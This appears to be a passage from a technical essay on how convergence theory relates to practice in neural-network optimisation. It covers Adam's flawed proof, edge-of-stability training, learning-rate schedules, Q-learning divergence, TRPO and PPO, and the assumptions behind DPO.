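Deep networks were also hard to train in practice. The blog post *CMU ML talks* (2007) reproduces an abstract in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that training from random weights appeared "to often get stuck in poor solutions". Such failures would have put engineers off even if a convergence theorem had existed. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio traced much of the difficulty to the scale of the starting weights and the choice of activation function. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a running average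 of past gradients. It had no stronger guarantee of convergence than its predecessors, but it had far more data, faster processors and better activation functions.

The lack of guarantees probably made neural networks less respectable in the 1990s and 2000s, and so discouraged researchers who might have solved these problems sooner. It probably wasn't the main obstacle, since the theory was still missing when neural networks became the dominant approach.

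### Local minima and saddle points

A tiny network shows why the loss is not convex and why this often does little harm. The network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and must learn to return the input unchanged, so *ab* should be 1. Its loss is ½(*ab* − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a loss of ½, which would be impossible if the loss were convex. Both solutions compute the same function, so it does not matter which one training finds. In a larger network, 100 hidden units in one layer can be reordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing the function the network computes.

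LeCun argued in 2007 that many local minima are equivalent and that large networks give very consistent results. He recommended using a network much larger than necessary, with regularisation. In a 2009 slide, he warned that the loss surface of a large network will be "horrible!" but added "(not really, actually)".

The point (0, 0) is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if *a* and *b* move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that in networks with many weights, most points with zero gradient and a high loss are saddle points. If each of 100 directions were independent and equally likely to curve up or down, the chance that all curve up would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The directions are not independent, but measurements on small networks supported the conclusion.

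Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to the usual kind of saddle point, where the function curves downwards in some direction. The proof sets no limit on how long gradient descent takes to escape such a point, and in 2017 Simon Du and colleagues constructed functions on which escaping takes exponentially many steps.

In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found bad local minima in networks with between 6 and 20 ReLU units, although adding a few units made them much rarer. Arnulf Jentzen and Adrian Riekert have since proved that standard training methods, including Adam, can fail with high probability to reach the global minimum of a shallow ReLU network. Other theorems show that training even small networks is computationally hard in the worst case. Engineers can accept these results because they need only a low loss, not the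 lowest possible one. Also in 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues found paths through weight space between separately trained image networks along which the loss stayed almost as low as at the ends. Large networks therefore seem to have broad, connected regions of good solutions, but no theorem proves this for the networks used in practice.

### Training at the edge of stability

Even if bad minima are rare, the descent lemma appears to limit the step size. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues checked whether training stays within this limit. They trained networks with full gradients, to remove the noise of random batches, and tracked the largest curvature of the loss.

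In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit on curvature is 200. The curvature rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, just as on the quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. It soon began to fall again, with many small rises, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. The curvature stayed at or just above 200. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the step size partway through a similar run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the curvature immediately began to climb towards the new limit.

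They found the same pattern in many architectures, including a small transformer. Staying below the limit would also have made training much slower. When they trained a standard image network with extremely small steps, its curvature rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. A step size that always satisfies the lemma would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16.

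The descent lemma is true, but its condition fails at every step size an engineer would want to use. Cohen and colleagues also tested the textbook advice to set the step size to 1 divided by the current curvature. This lowered the loss at every step but did much worse overall than a fixed step size based on the initial curvature.

The tiny network from before shows how training can converge even when its steps are initially too large. Its solutions lie along the curve *ab* = 1, where the largest curvature of the loss is *a*² + *b*². Near *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.25 this is about 16, but with a step size of *η* = 0.2, gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 10. Starting from *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.26, the product *ab* is 1.04, and it swings further from 1 at each step until it reaches −4.8 after seven steps. But each step also multiplies *a*² − *b*² by 1 − *η*²(*ab* − 1)², so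 large swings make the two weights more equal in size, which lowers the curvature they settle at. On the eighth step the product is 0.86, and the weights then settle near 0.73 and 1.38, where the curvature is only 2.4.

In 2020 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues observed such "catapults" in real networks that started with too much curvature. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training at the edge may be an endless series of very small catapults. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function and proved that training on it ends with a curvature just below the limit. The mathematics is still developing, for instance in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

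Curvature settles at a predictable threshold only when training uses gradients computed on the full dataset, but larger steps still lead to flatter regions with random batches. Curvature also rises less in very wide networks and on easy tasks.

### Adam and its faulty proof

A single step size works poorly when some features are much rarer than others. *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Hazan and Singer, 2010) addressed this with AdaGrad, which gives each weight its own step size. It divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's squared gradients so far. If a word first appears in the 10,000th document, AdaGrad takes a full-sized step for that word's weight, while gradient descent with steps proportional to 1/√*t* takes a step a hundredth of the original size.

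AdaGrad came out of a theorem about regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight. For convex losses, Duchi and colleagues proved that the regret is at most √2*D* times the sum, over all weights, of the square root of that weight's total squared gradient. Here *D* is the largest distance between any weight and its best value. The bound is as good as if someone had chosen the best fixed scaling for each weight after seeing all the data. When most features are rare in a particular way, the bound after *T* rounds grows with the number of weights *d* as log *d* × √*T*, whereas the standard bound for gradient descent grows as √(*dT*). The theorem does not assume that the data are i.i.d. Engineers adopted AdaGrad, and in 2012 Google used it to train some of the largest networks of the time.

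AdaGrad's sums only grow, so its steps keep shrinking, often too fast for deep networks. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, replaced the sums with averages that gradually forget old gradients. For each weight *θ* with current gradient *g*, Adam computes

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*θ* ← *θ* − *αm*/(√*v* + *ε*).

Adam's default settings are *α* = 0.001, *β*₁ = 0.9, *β*₂ = 0.999 and *ε* = 10⁻⁸. Because *m* and *v* start at zero, Adam rescales both to correct for this in early steps. If every gradient becomes 100 times larger, *m* and √*v* do too, so the step hardly changes, which makes *α* easy to choose.

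Kingma and Ba also presented a proof that, for convex losses and shrinking steps, Adam's average regret falls to zero. They noted that the analysis did not cover neural networks, on which Adam nevertheless did well. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), which first appeared in 2018, showed that the proof was wrong because it assumes that a weight's effective step size, *α*/√*v*, never increases. This is true of AdaGrad, but Adam gives older gradients less and less weight, so *v* can fall after a large gradient and the effective step can grow again.

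Their counterexample has one weight *x* between −1 and 1. The loss is *Cx* on every third step, with *C* above 2, and −*x* on the other two. Over three steps the slopes add up to *C* − 2, which is positive, so the best choice is *x* = −1. Take *C* = 3, *β*₁ = 0 and *β*₂ = 0.1. Once the averages settle, each cycle goes as follows:

| Slope | √*v* | Movement of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05*α* |
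| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76*α* |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97*α* |

The large gradient inflates *v*, which shrinks the step just when that gradient should count most, and its effect has largely faded by the third step. The weight moves 0.68*α* in the wrong direction each cycle and ends at 1, the worst available point. Reddi and colleagues proved that similar examples exist for all constant settings with *β*₁ < √*β*₂, which include the defaults.

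*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi et al., 2018), which won a best paper award, proposed a repair to Adam called AMSGrad. AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest running average of squared gradients so far, so the effective step cannot grow. The paper proved a regret bound proportional to √*T*, apart from a small logarithmic factor. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that this proof also contained a mistake, since it treated settings that change over time as if they were equal. They supplied a new proof and a further variant.

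Engineers mostly kept using Adam. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with Adam or its close variant AdamW, using *β*₁ = 0.9 and *β*₂ = 0.95, values that the counterexamples also cover. In 2021 Robin Schmidt and colleagues compared fifteen optimisers, including AMSGrad, in more than 50,000 training runs and found that none consistently beat Adam.

### Which comes first, the problem or the settings?

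Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain why the counterexamples mattered so little in practice. Reddi and colleagues fix Adam's settings first and then construct a problem on which they fail, whereas an engineer has a fixed problem and adjusts the settings. For a fixed problem, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if *β*₂ is above some threshold and *β*₁ < √*β*₂. If *β*₂ is too small, Adam can diverge. They also tried 2,500 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets. Large values of *β*₂ gave low training error with almost any *β*₁, and small values of both gave higher error.

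The threshold for *β*₂ rises as batches get smaller, so Zhang and colleagues advise engineers who have trouble with small batches to raise *β*₂, and they cite supporting experiments on language models. Their proof assumes that curvature stays below a fixed limit and that steps shrink, and it shows only that the gradient becomes zero or small. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) extends convergence results to losses without smooth slopes.

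In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty strengthened the negative result in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, proving that every constant choice of *β*₁ and *β*₂ fails on some problem whose slopes are all between 1 and 3 in size. Their example again cycles through three slopes, 2 + *δ*, −1 and −1, with a small *δ* that depends on the settings. AdamW and several other variants also fail on it, and the failure also occurs when the slopes come in random order.

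The average regret in this example is 2*δ*/3 per step. For GPT-3's settings, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that *δ* must be below about 0.003, so Adam loses at most about 0.002 per step compared with the best choice. Adam goes wrong here only when the right and wrong directions are almost equally good. Rarer and larger gradients, as in the earlier theorem, can do more harm. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

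### A convex bound for learning-rate schedules

Engineers usually change the learning rate during training according to a schedule. Two such schedules came from experiments rather than theory. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve that depends on the planned length of the run. A newer alternative keeps it constant for most of the run and then reduces it to zero in a final "cooldown", during which the loss drops suddenly.

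Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared these schedules with a bound that Aaron Defazio and colleagues had proved in 2023. The bound is for stochastic gradient descent on convex losses, which may have kinks. For a constant step *η* over *T* steps, it limits the expected excess loss at the end to

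*D*²/(2*ηT*) + *ηG*²(1 + *H*)/2,

where *D* is the distance from the start to the solution, *G* limits the size of the gradients, and *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*T* − 1). Small steps make the first term large because training covers too little distance, and large steps make the second term large because of noise. The best constant step gives *DG*√((1 + *H*)/*T*). For 100,000 steps, the factor √(1 + *H*) is about 3.6, and it grows slowly with longer training. A cooldown over a fixed share of the run replaces it with a factor that does not grow.

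When Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound for each schedule, the curves closely resembled the loss curves of a language model with 210 million parameters. The bound falls suddenly during the cooldown, as the measured loss does. It also predicts that the best learning rate for the cosine schedule is about twice that for the constant schedule with cooldown, which agrees with earlier experiments.

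Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to make new predictions about how to change the learning rate when extending a run. If the rate was tuned for 50,000 steps, the bound implies that the rate for the extra steps should be 0.525 times the original when the run doubles in length, and 0.375 times when it quadruples. On models with 124 and 210 million parameters, these changes lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. Achieving the same improvement at the old rate would take 6 to 7 per cent more training.

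The second prediction from the bound was that the learning rate should be about twice as high when the cooldown lasts the whole run instead of the last 20 per cent. Measurements on the smaller model matched this almost exactly. The final loss with the longer cooldown was 2.954, compared with 2.966 for the best run with the shorter one.

These gains are small but worth having, since a better schedule requires no extra compute. But the evidence comes from small models, and the real runs used AdamW, which the bound does not cover.

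### Shampoo and Muon

Theory has also suggested new optimisers. AdaGrad scales each weight's update separately, but Duchi and colleagues also analysed a version that accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this version needs a table with a trillion entries. In 2018 Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer proposed Shampoo, which instead keeps two tables of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. They proved a regret bound for it, again for convex losses.

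Nagwekar (2025) notes in *Towards Guided Descent* that Shampoo reached the target performance fastest in AlgoPerf, a public contest between training algorithms. In the 2024 round, it was about 28 per cent faster than a well-tuned variant of Adam. This is good evidence of Shampoo's speed because the contest fixed the tasks, hardware and tuning rules.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in late 2024, is simpler. It treats a layer's averaged gradient as a matrix, which stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and makes all these amounts equal to 1. If the gradient stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, Muon's update stretches both equally. Shampoo does the same if it uses only the current gradient. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed in 2024 that, to a first approximation, this update lowers the loss the most among all updates with the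 same spectral norm. The spectral norm is a more natural measure of a change to a layer than the sizes of the changes to individual weights. The same reasoning leads to rules for scaling learning rates with a network's width.

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters. But that year Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned Muon, AdamW and nine other optimisers with equal care, and found that the best matrix-based methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Some earlier reports of larger gains had compared a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned AdamW.

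Muon has thus been used to train some very large models, while Shampoo's use has remained more specialised. Neither has displaced Adam, which Zhang and colleagues still described in March 2026 as the default for training neural networks, including language models. Several leading companies do not publish their training methods, so outsiders cannot say exactly how widely each optimiser is used. Muon also has no convergence guarantee that Adam lacks, since Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample applies to Muon too.

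### Why false assumptions can give true predictions

Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for the close match between their convex bound and non-convex training. Part of the reason may be that the proof needs the convex inequality only between points that training visits, and between those points and the solution. The loss can have any shape elsewhere. Some researchers have found evidence that neural network losses come close to satisfying such conditions along the training path, although this evidence is not a proof.

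The bound also allows for kinks in the loss, so it doesn't need a limit on curvature. The edge-of-stability experiments therefore don't count against it, although they do break the one condition the descent lemma depends on. The useful predictions are ratios, such as 0.525, in which the unknown quantities *D* and *G* cancel out because they scale every learning rate by the same factor. A bound can be far from the real loss and still give the right ratio.

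The match may instead be a result of selection, because optimisation theory contains many bounds and some will resemble real loss curves by chance. Schaipp and colleagues found that a more common type of convex bound, for the best step instead of the last one, does not resemble real loss curves at all. The match also weakens if the gradients shrink to zero. But chance does not easily explain why the two predictions about new learning rates succeeded, since they were tested only after the bound had been chosen.

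Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to work in this way, by accurately predicting typical behaviour rather than proving worst-case limits. Physicists also use approximations they know are false, but they have usually measured where each one fails. Nobody has yet done this for the schedule bound, so an engineer who applies it to a model a thousand times larger is relying on extrapolation rather than the theorem.

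## Guarantees in reinforcement learning and preference training

Convergence theorems for gradient descent usually take the training data as given. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent collects its own data by acting. At each step it observes a state, such as a chess position, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward *k* steps away multiplied by *γ*ᵏ. If the discount factor *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Whenever the policy changes, the agent visits different states, so the i.i.d. assumption fails.

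### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, it updates one estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *η*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *η*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)],

where *η* is the step size and the maximum is over all actions *b*.

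*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that Q-learning's value estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry must meet Robbins and Monro's two conditions. The proof represents each experience as a card in a deck. Replaying the cards defines an artificial environment whose optimal values are exactly those in the current table, and this environment approaches the real one as the deck grows.

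The agent doesn't have to act well while it learns. It can even act at random, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Watkins and Dayan concede that "infinitely often" is a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. The table is the bigger obstacle in practice. A learner that sees four frames of a video game, each with 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey, would need entries for about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰ possible inputs. Engineers therefore replace the table with a function that has far fewer adjustable weights, though Watkins and Dayan had already warned in 1992 that Q-learning may then fail to converge.

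### The deadly triad

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave a small example of such a failure in 1997. Two states share a single weight *w*, and their estimated values are *w* for the first and 2*w* for the second. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so the right answer is *w* = 0. With *γ* = 0.9, an update at the first state moves its estimate towards 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*. This increases *w*, which also increases the target. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies *w* by 1.08, and 100 updates multiply it by about 2,200.

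The failure requires three conditions, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. The first is function approximation, since a table would store the two values separately. The second is bootstrapping, or using one estimate as the target for another; a target made of actual rewards would be zero. The third is off-policy data, which do not match what the current policy would produce. An agent following its own policy would spend several steps in the second state, and the updates there would move *w* back towards zero.

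According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), such results led most researchers to focus for some time on linear function approximators, which have better convergence guarantees. The two-state example only partly supports this choice, because its estimates are also linear in *w*. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in the same work that linear methods converge when the data are on-policy.

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind combined all three ingredients in DQN, a deep network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. DQN uses Q-learning, bootstraps after one step, and trains on stored past experience, which makes its data even more off-policy. The 2015 version also computes its targets with a separate copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, so that an update cannot immediately raise its own target.

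To find out why this worked, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and *γ* was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Estimates never grew without limit in any run, but they often passed 100, which the researchers called soft divergence. It happened in 61 per cent of runs with plain Q-learning and 33 per cent with a variant that corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate, and was rarest with a separate target network. For plain Q-learning, the rate also depended on other settings:

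| Change | Soft divergence before, per cent of runs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of actual reward before bootstrapping, instead of one | 94 | 21 |
| Larger network | 53 | 67 |
| Replaying surprising experiences much more often, which makes data more off-policy | 52 | 77 |

Less bootstrapping and less off-policy data helped, as the theory suggests. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but they diverged more and still played better. Estimates often exceeded a million and then came back down. Estimates also recover in the two-state example if the learner has one more adjustable number, so flexible networks may recover where a single weight cannot. A target network alone does not explain the recovery, since in the original example it only slows the divergence.

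Theory has partly caught up with practice. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved that linear methods converge when they use a target network, a penalty on large weights and a modified update rule. But *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) still describes a field that uses large function approximators while its standard guarantees cover only tabular and near-tabular cases.

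### A bound on policy improvement

An agent can start from a policy and improve it in steps instead of estimating optimal values. The obvious step is to switch to the action with the highest estimated value in each state. If the estimates are wrong by up to *ε*, the new policy can be worse than the old one by as much as 2*γε*/(1 − *γ*), which is 198*ε* when *γ* = 0.99.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed taking a smaller step by following the new policy with probability *α* and the old one otherwise. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action once and then return to the old policy than to follow the old policy throughout. Let *A* be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visits. The mixed policy visits somewhat different states, so *A* is only an approximate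 guide to the benefit. The expected gain grows in proportion to *α* and the possible harm roughly in proportion to *α*², so a small enough step must help if *A* is positive. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and *R*, choosing *α* = (1 − *γ*)*A*/(4*R*) guarantees an improvement of at least *A*²/(8*R*).

The guaranteed steps are tiny. With *R* = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and an advantage as large as 0.1, the agent may follow the new policy only 0.025 per cent of the time, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

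*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extends the bound from mixtures of policies to any change of policy. The new return is at least the old return plus the gain estimated on the old policy's states, minus *CD*. Here *D* is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and *C* = 4*εγ*/(1 − *γ*)², where *ε* is now the largest advantage of any action. If each step maximises this lower bound, the new policy is never worse than the old one.

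Schulman and colleagues noted that this penalty would make steps very small, so they gave their algorithm, TRPO, a looser rule. It maximises the estimated gain while keeping the *average* divergence below a limit that the engineer chooses. With *γ* = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600*εD*, while the estimated gain cannot exceed about 141*ε*√*D*. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if *D* is below about 0.000013. When Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tuned TRPO on simulated robots, the best limits on average divergence were between 0.04 and 0.13, thousands of times larger than that threshold.

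Later theorems partly justified TRPO's looser rule. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that uses the average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a similar result to bound how much worse a TRPO step can make the policy. This is a weaker guarantee than the original one of steady improvement.

### PPO and its clipped objective

TRPO is complicated to run, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its constraint with a simpler device. Let *ρ* be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and *A* the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

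min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 0.8, 1.2)*A*),

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearest end. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, the objective rewards raising it to 0.12 but no further. On seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, this version averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and a version with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39.

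Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio outside the range but does not prevent it, so PPO has no improvement guarantee. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each update, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. The clipped objective therefore does not limit the size of the first step. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit during training, although the average KL divergence stayed small.

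They also found nine additions in the standard PPO software that its paper hardly described or left out. These included rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations, lowering the learning rate over time and choosing different starting weights. Comparing both algorithms with and without such additions gave these average rewards on three simulated robots:

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
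|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

PPO with its additions beat TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points, but without them the differences were −56, 99 and 88. Most of PPO's advantage on these tasks therefore came from the additions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the last row as showing that PPO does equally well without clipping, which is true for the humanoid but not for the walker. The unclipped version also used additions chosen by search, while ordinary PPO used a standard set. The survey cites two later studies that also found that details matter. One trained 250,000 agents, and the other listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on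 Atari games.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) likewise attributes PPO's success to informative gradients, stabilising techniques and the general robustness of stochastic gradient methods. Engineers got the idea of limiting each policy change from the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain why PPO works so well.

### Training language models

OpenAI used PPO in 2022 to train ChatGPT from human ratings. When PPO is applied to a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. Published work from 2026 mostly uses descendants of PPO, and *BandPO* (2026) describes clipping as the dominant approach, though leading American companies reveal little about their own algorithms.

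The best-known descendant is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that each answer should be compared with. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25, before rescaling. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) reports that GRPO, in its first application, raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent.

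According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek then used GRPO to train the reasoning model R1-Zero, with rewards from simple rules about correctness and format. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with GRPO, keeping both PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. *APPO* (2026) lists further variants from Chinese companies, including ByteDance's DAPO and MiniMax's CISPO.

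*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that clipping suits language models poorly because the ratio for one sampled token is a noisy estimate of how far the whole policy has moved. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the ratio and triggers clipping, though it barely changes the policy. Yet clipping allows a common token to rise from 0.80 to 0.96, which cuts the combined probability of all other tokens from 0.20 to 0.04. The paper derives new improvement bounds for answers of limited length without discounting. *EPIC* (2026) uses the TRPO framework to derive different clipping limits and reports better reasoning than with ordinary clipping. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from the TRPO bound. Researchers are thus still deriving new algorithms from the bound eleven years later, even though language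 models violate its conditions.

### Eliminating the reward

Most questions have no automatic check for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to earn a high reward. A KL penalty of strength *β* keeps the policy *π* close to a reference policy *π*₀, usually the model before this stage. For a given question, the aim is to maximise the average over answers *y* of

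*r*(*y*) − *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)),

with answers drawn from *π*. Researchers already knew the exact solution,

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)/*Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, solve this equation for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = *β* ln(*π*\*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*, and substitute. The aim becomes *β* ln *Z* minus *β* times the KL divergence between *π* and *π*\*. That divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so *π*\* is the best policy. For example, if two answers are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1 and 0, then with *β* = 0.5 the better one gets a weight of e² = 7.4 against 1, and so a probability of 88 per cent.

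Nobody can compute *Z* for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. They assumed the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability *σ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Both answers share the same *Z*, so it cancels in the difference. The engineer can then fit the policy directly to comparisons between a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected one *y*₂ by minimising

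−ln *σ*(*β* ln(*π*(*y*₁)/*π*₀(*y*₁)) − *β* ln(*π*(*y*₂)/*π*₀(*y*₂))).

This method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO came directly from a derivation, and engineers adopted it quickly and widely. Meta used it to train Llama 3 in 2024.

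The *β* ln *Z* term cancels only when answers are compared in pairs. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses methods in the style of Moonshot's Kimi models, which use the same exponential formula but with a reward for each answer. These methods must replace *β* ln *Z* with an estimate, such as the average reward. The paper proves that this generally biases the objective and bounds the resulting error.

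### When DPO's assumptions fail

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the comparisons cover enough of the possible answers, and the policy class contains the optimal policy *π*\*.

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a single score, so it cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also fits an infinite difference in reward when one answer wins every comparison with another. As Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023, DPO then keeps pushing the loser's probability towards zero, however large *β* is. This case is common because preference datasets often contain only one comparison of each pair.

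Coverage matters because the DPO loss is computed only on answers in the data. In 2024 Yuda Song and colleagues constructed a case in which a policy's implied rewards are nearly right on the data while the policy is far from the reference. RLHF is less prone to this problem because it samples from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to those samples.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) argues that good coverage is still not enough. Suppose that answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and that the policy has a single weight *θ*, which makes their probabilities proportional to e^*θ*, e^(−*θ*) and 1. At *θ* = 0 each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. The policy can make A more likely only by making B less likely. Suppose also that almost all comparisons in the data are between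 A and C, and that A wins 73 per cent of them. With *β* = 1, DPO fits these data by setting *θ* near 1, which lowers the probability of B, the best answer, to 9 per cent and the average reward to about 0.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set *θ* near −1, raising the probability of B to about 67 per cent and the average reward to 1.42.

More data with the same mix of pairs would not help, but a dataset made up mostly of comparisons of A with B would push *θ* in the right direction. A real language model has billions of weights, but far fewer than there are possible questions and answers, so the policies it can represent almost certainly don't include *π*\* either. The example shows that DPO can make a policy worse, but not how often this happens.

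Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which gives every training answer an extra adjustable number that can account for the part of its reward that the policy cannot express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. The gain is large, but the extra numbers could also account for mistakes in the labels, so it is not clear that the theory's explanation is right.

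The most studied failure is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable during training. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so it improves even if the preferred answer falls to half its original probability, provided the rejected one falls further, say to a twentieth. The lost probability goes to other answers, which is harmless if the original two were poor and the others are better. But in 2024 Noam Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, and probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent as a result.

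*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts that Razin's group and others trace much of the problem to pairs of similar answers, and it offers a separate training method for pairs whose answers the model can barely tell apart. It adds that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and lowering their probability does real harm.

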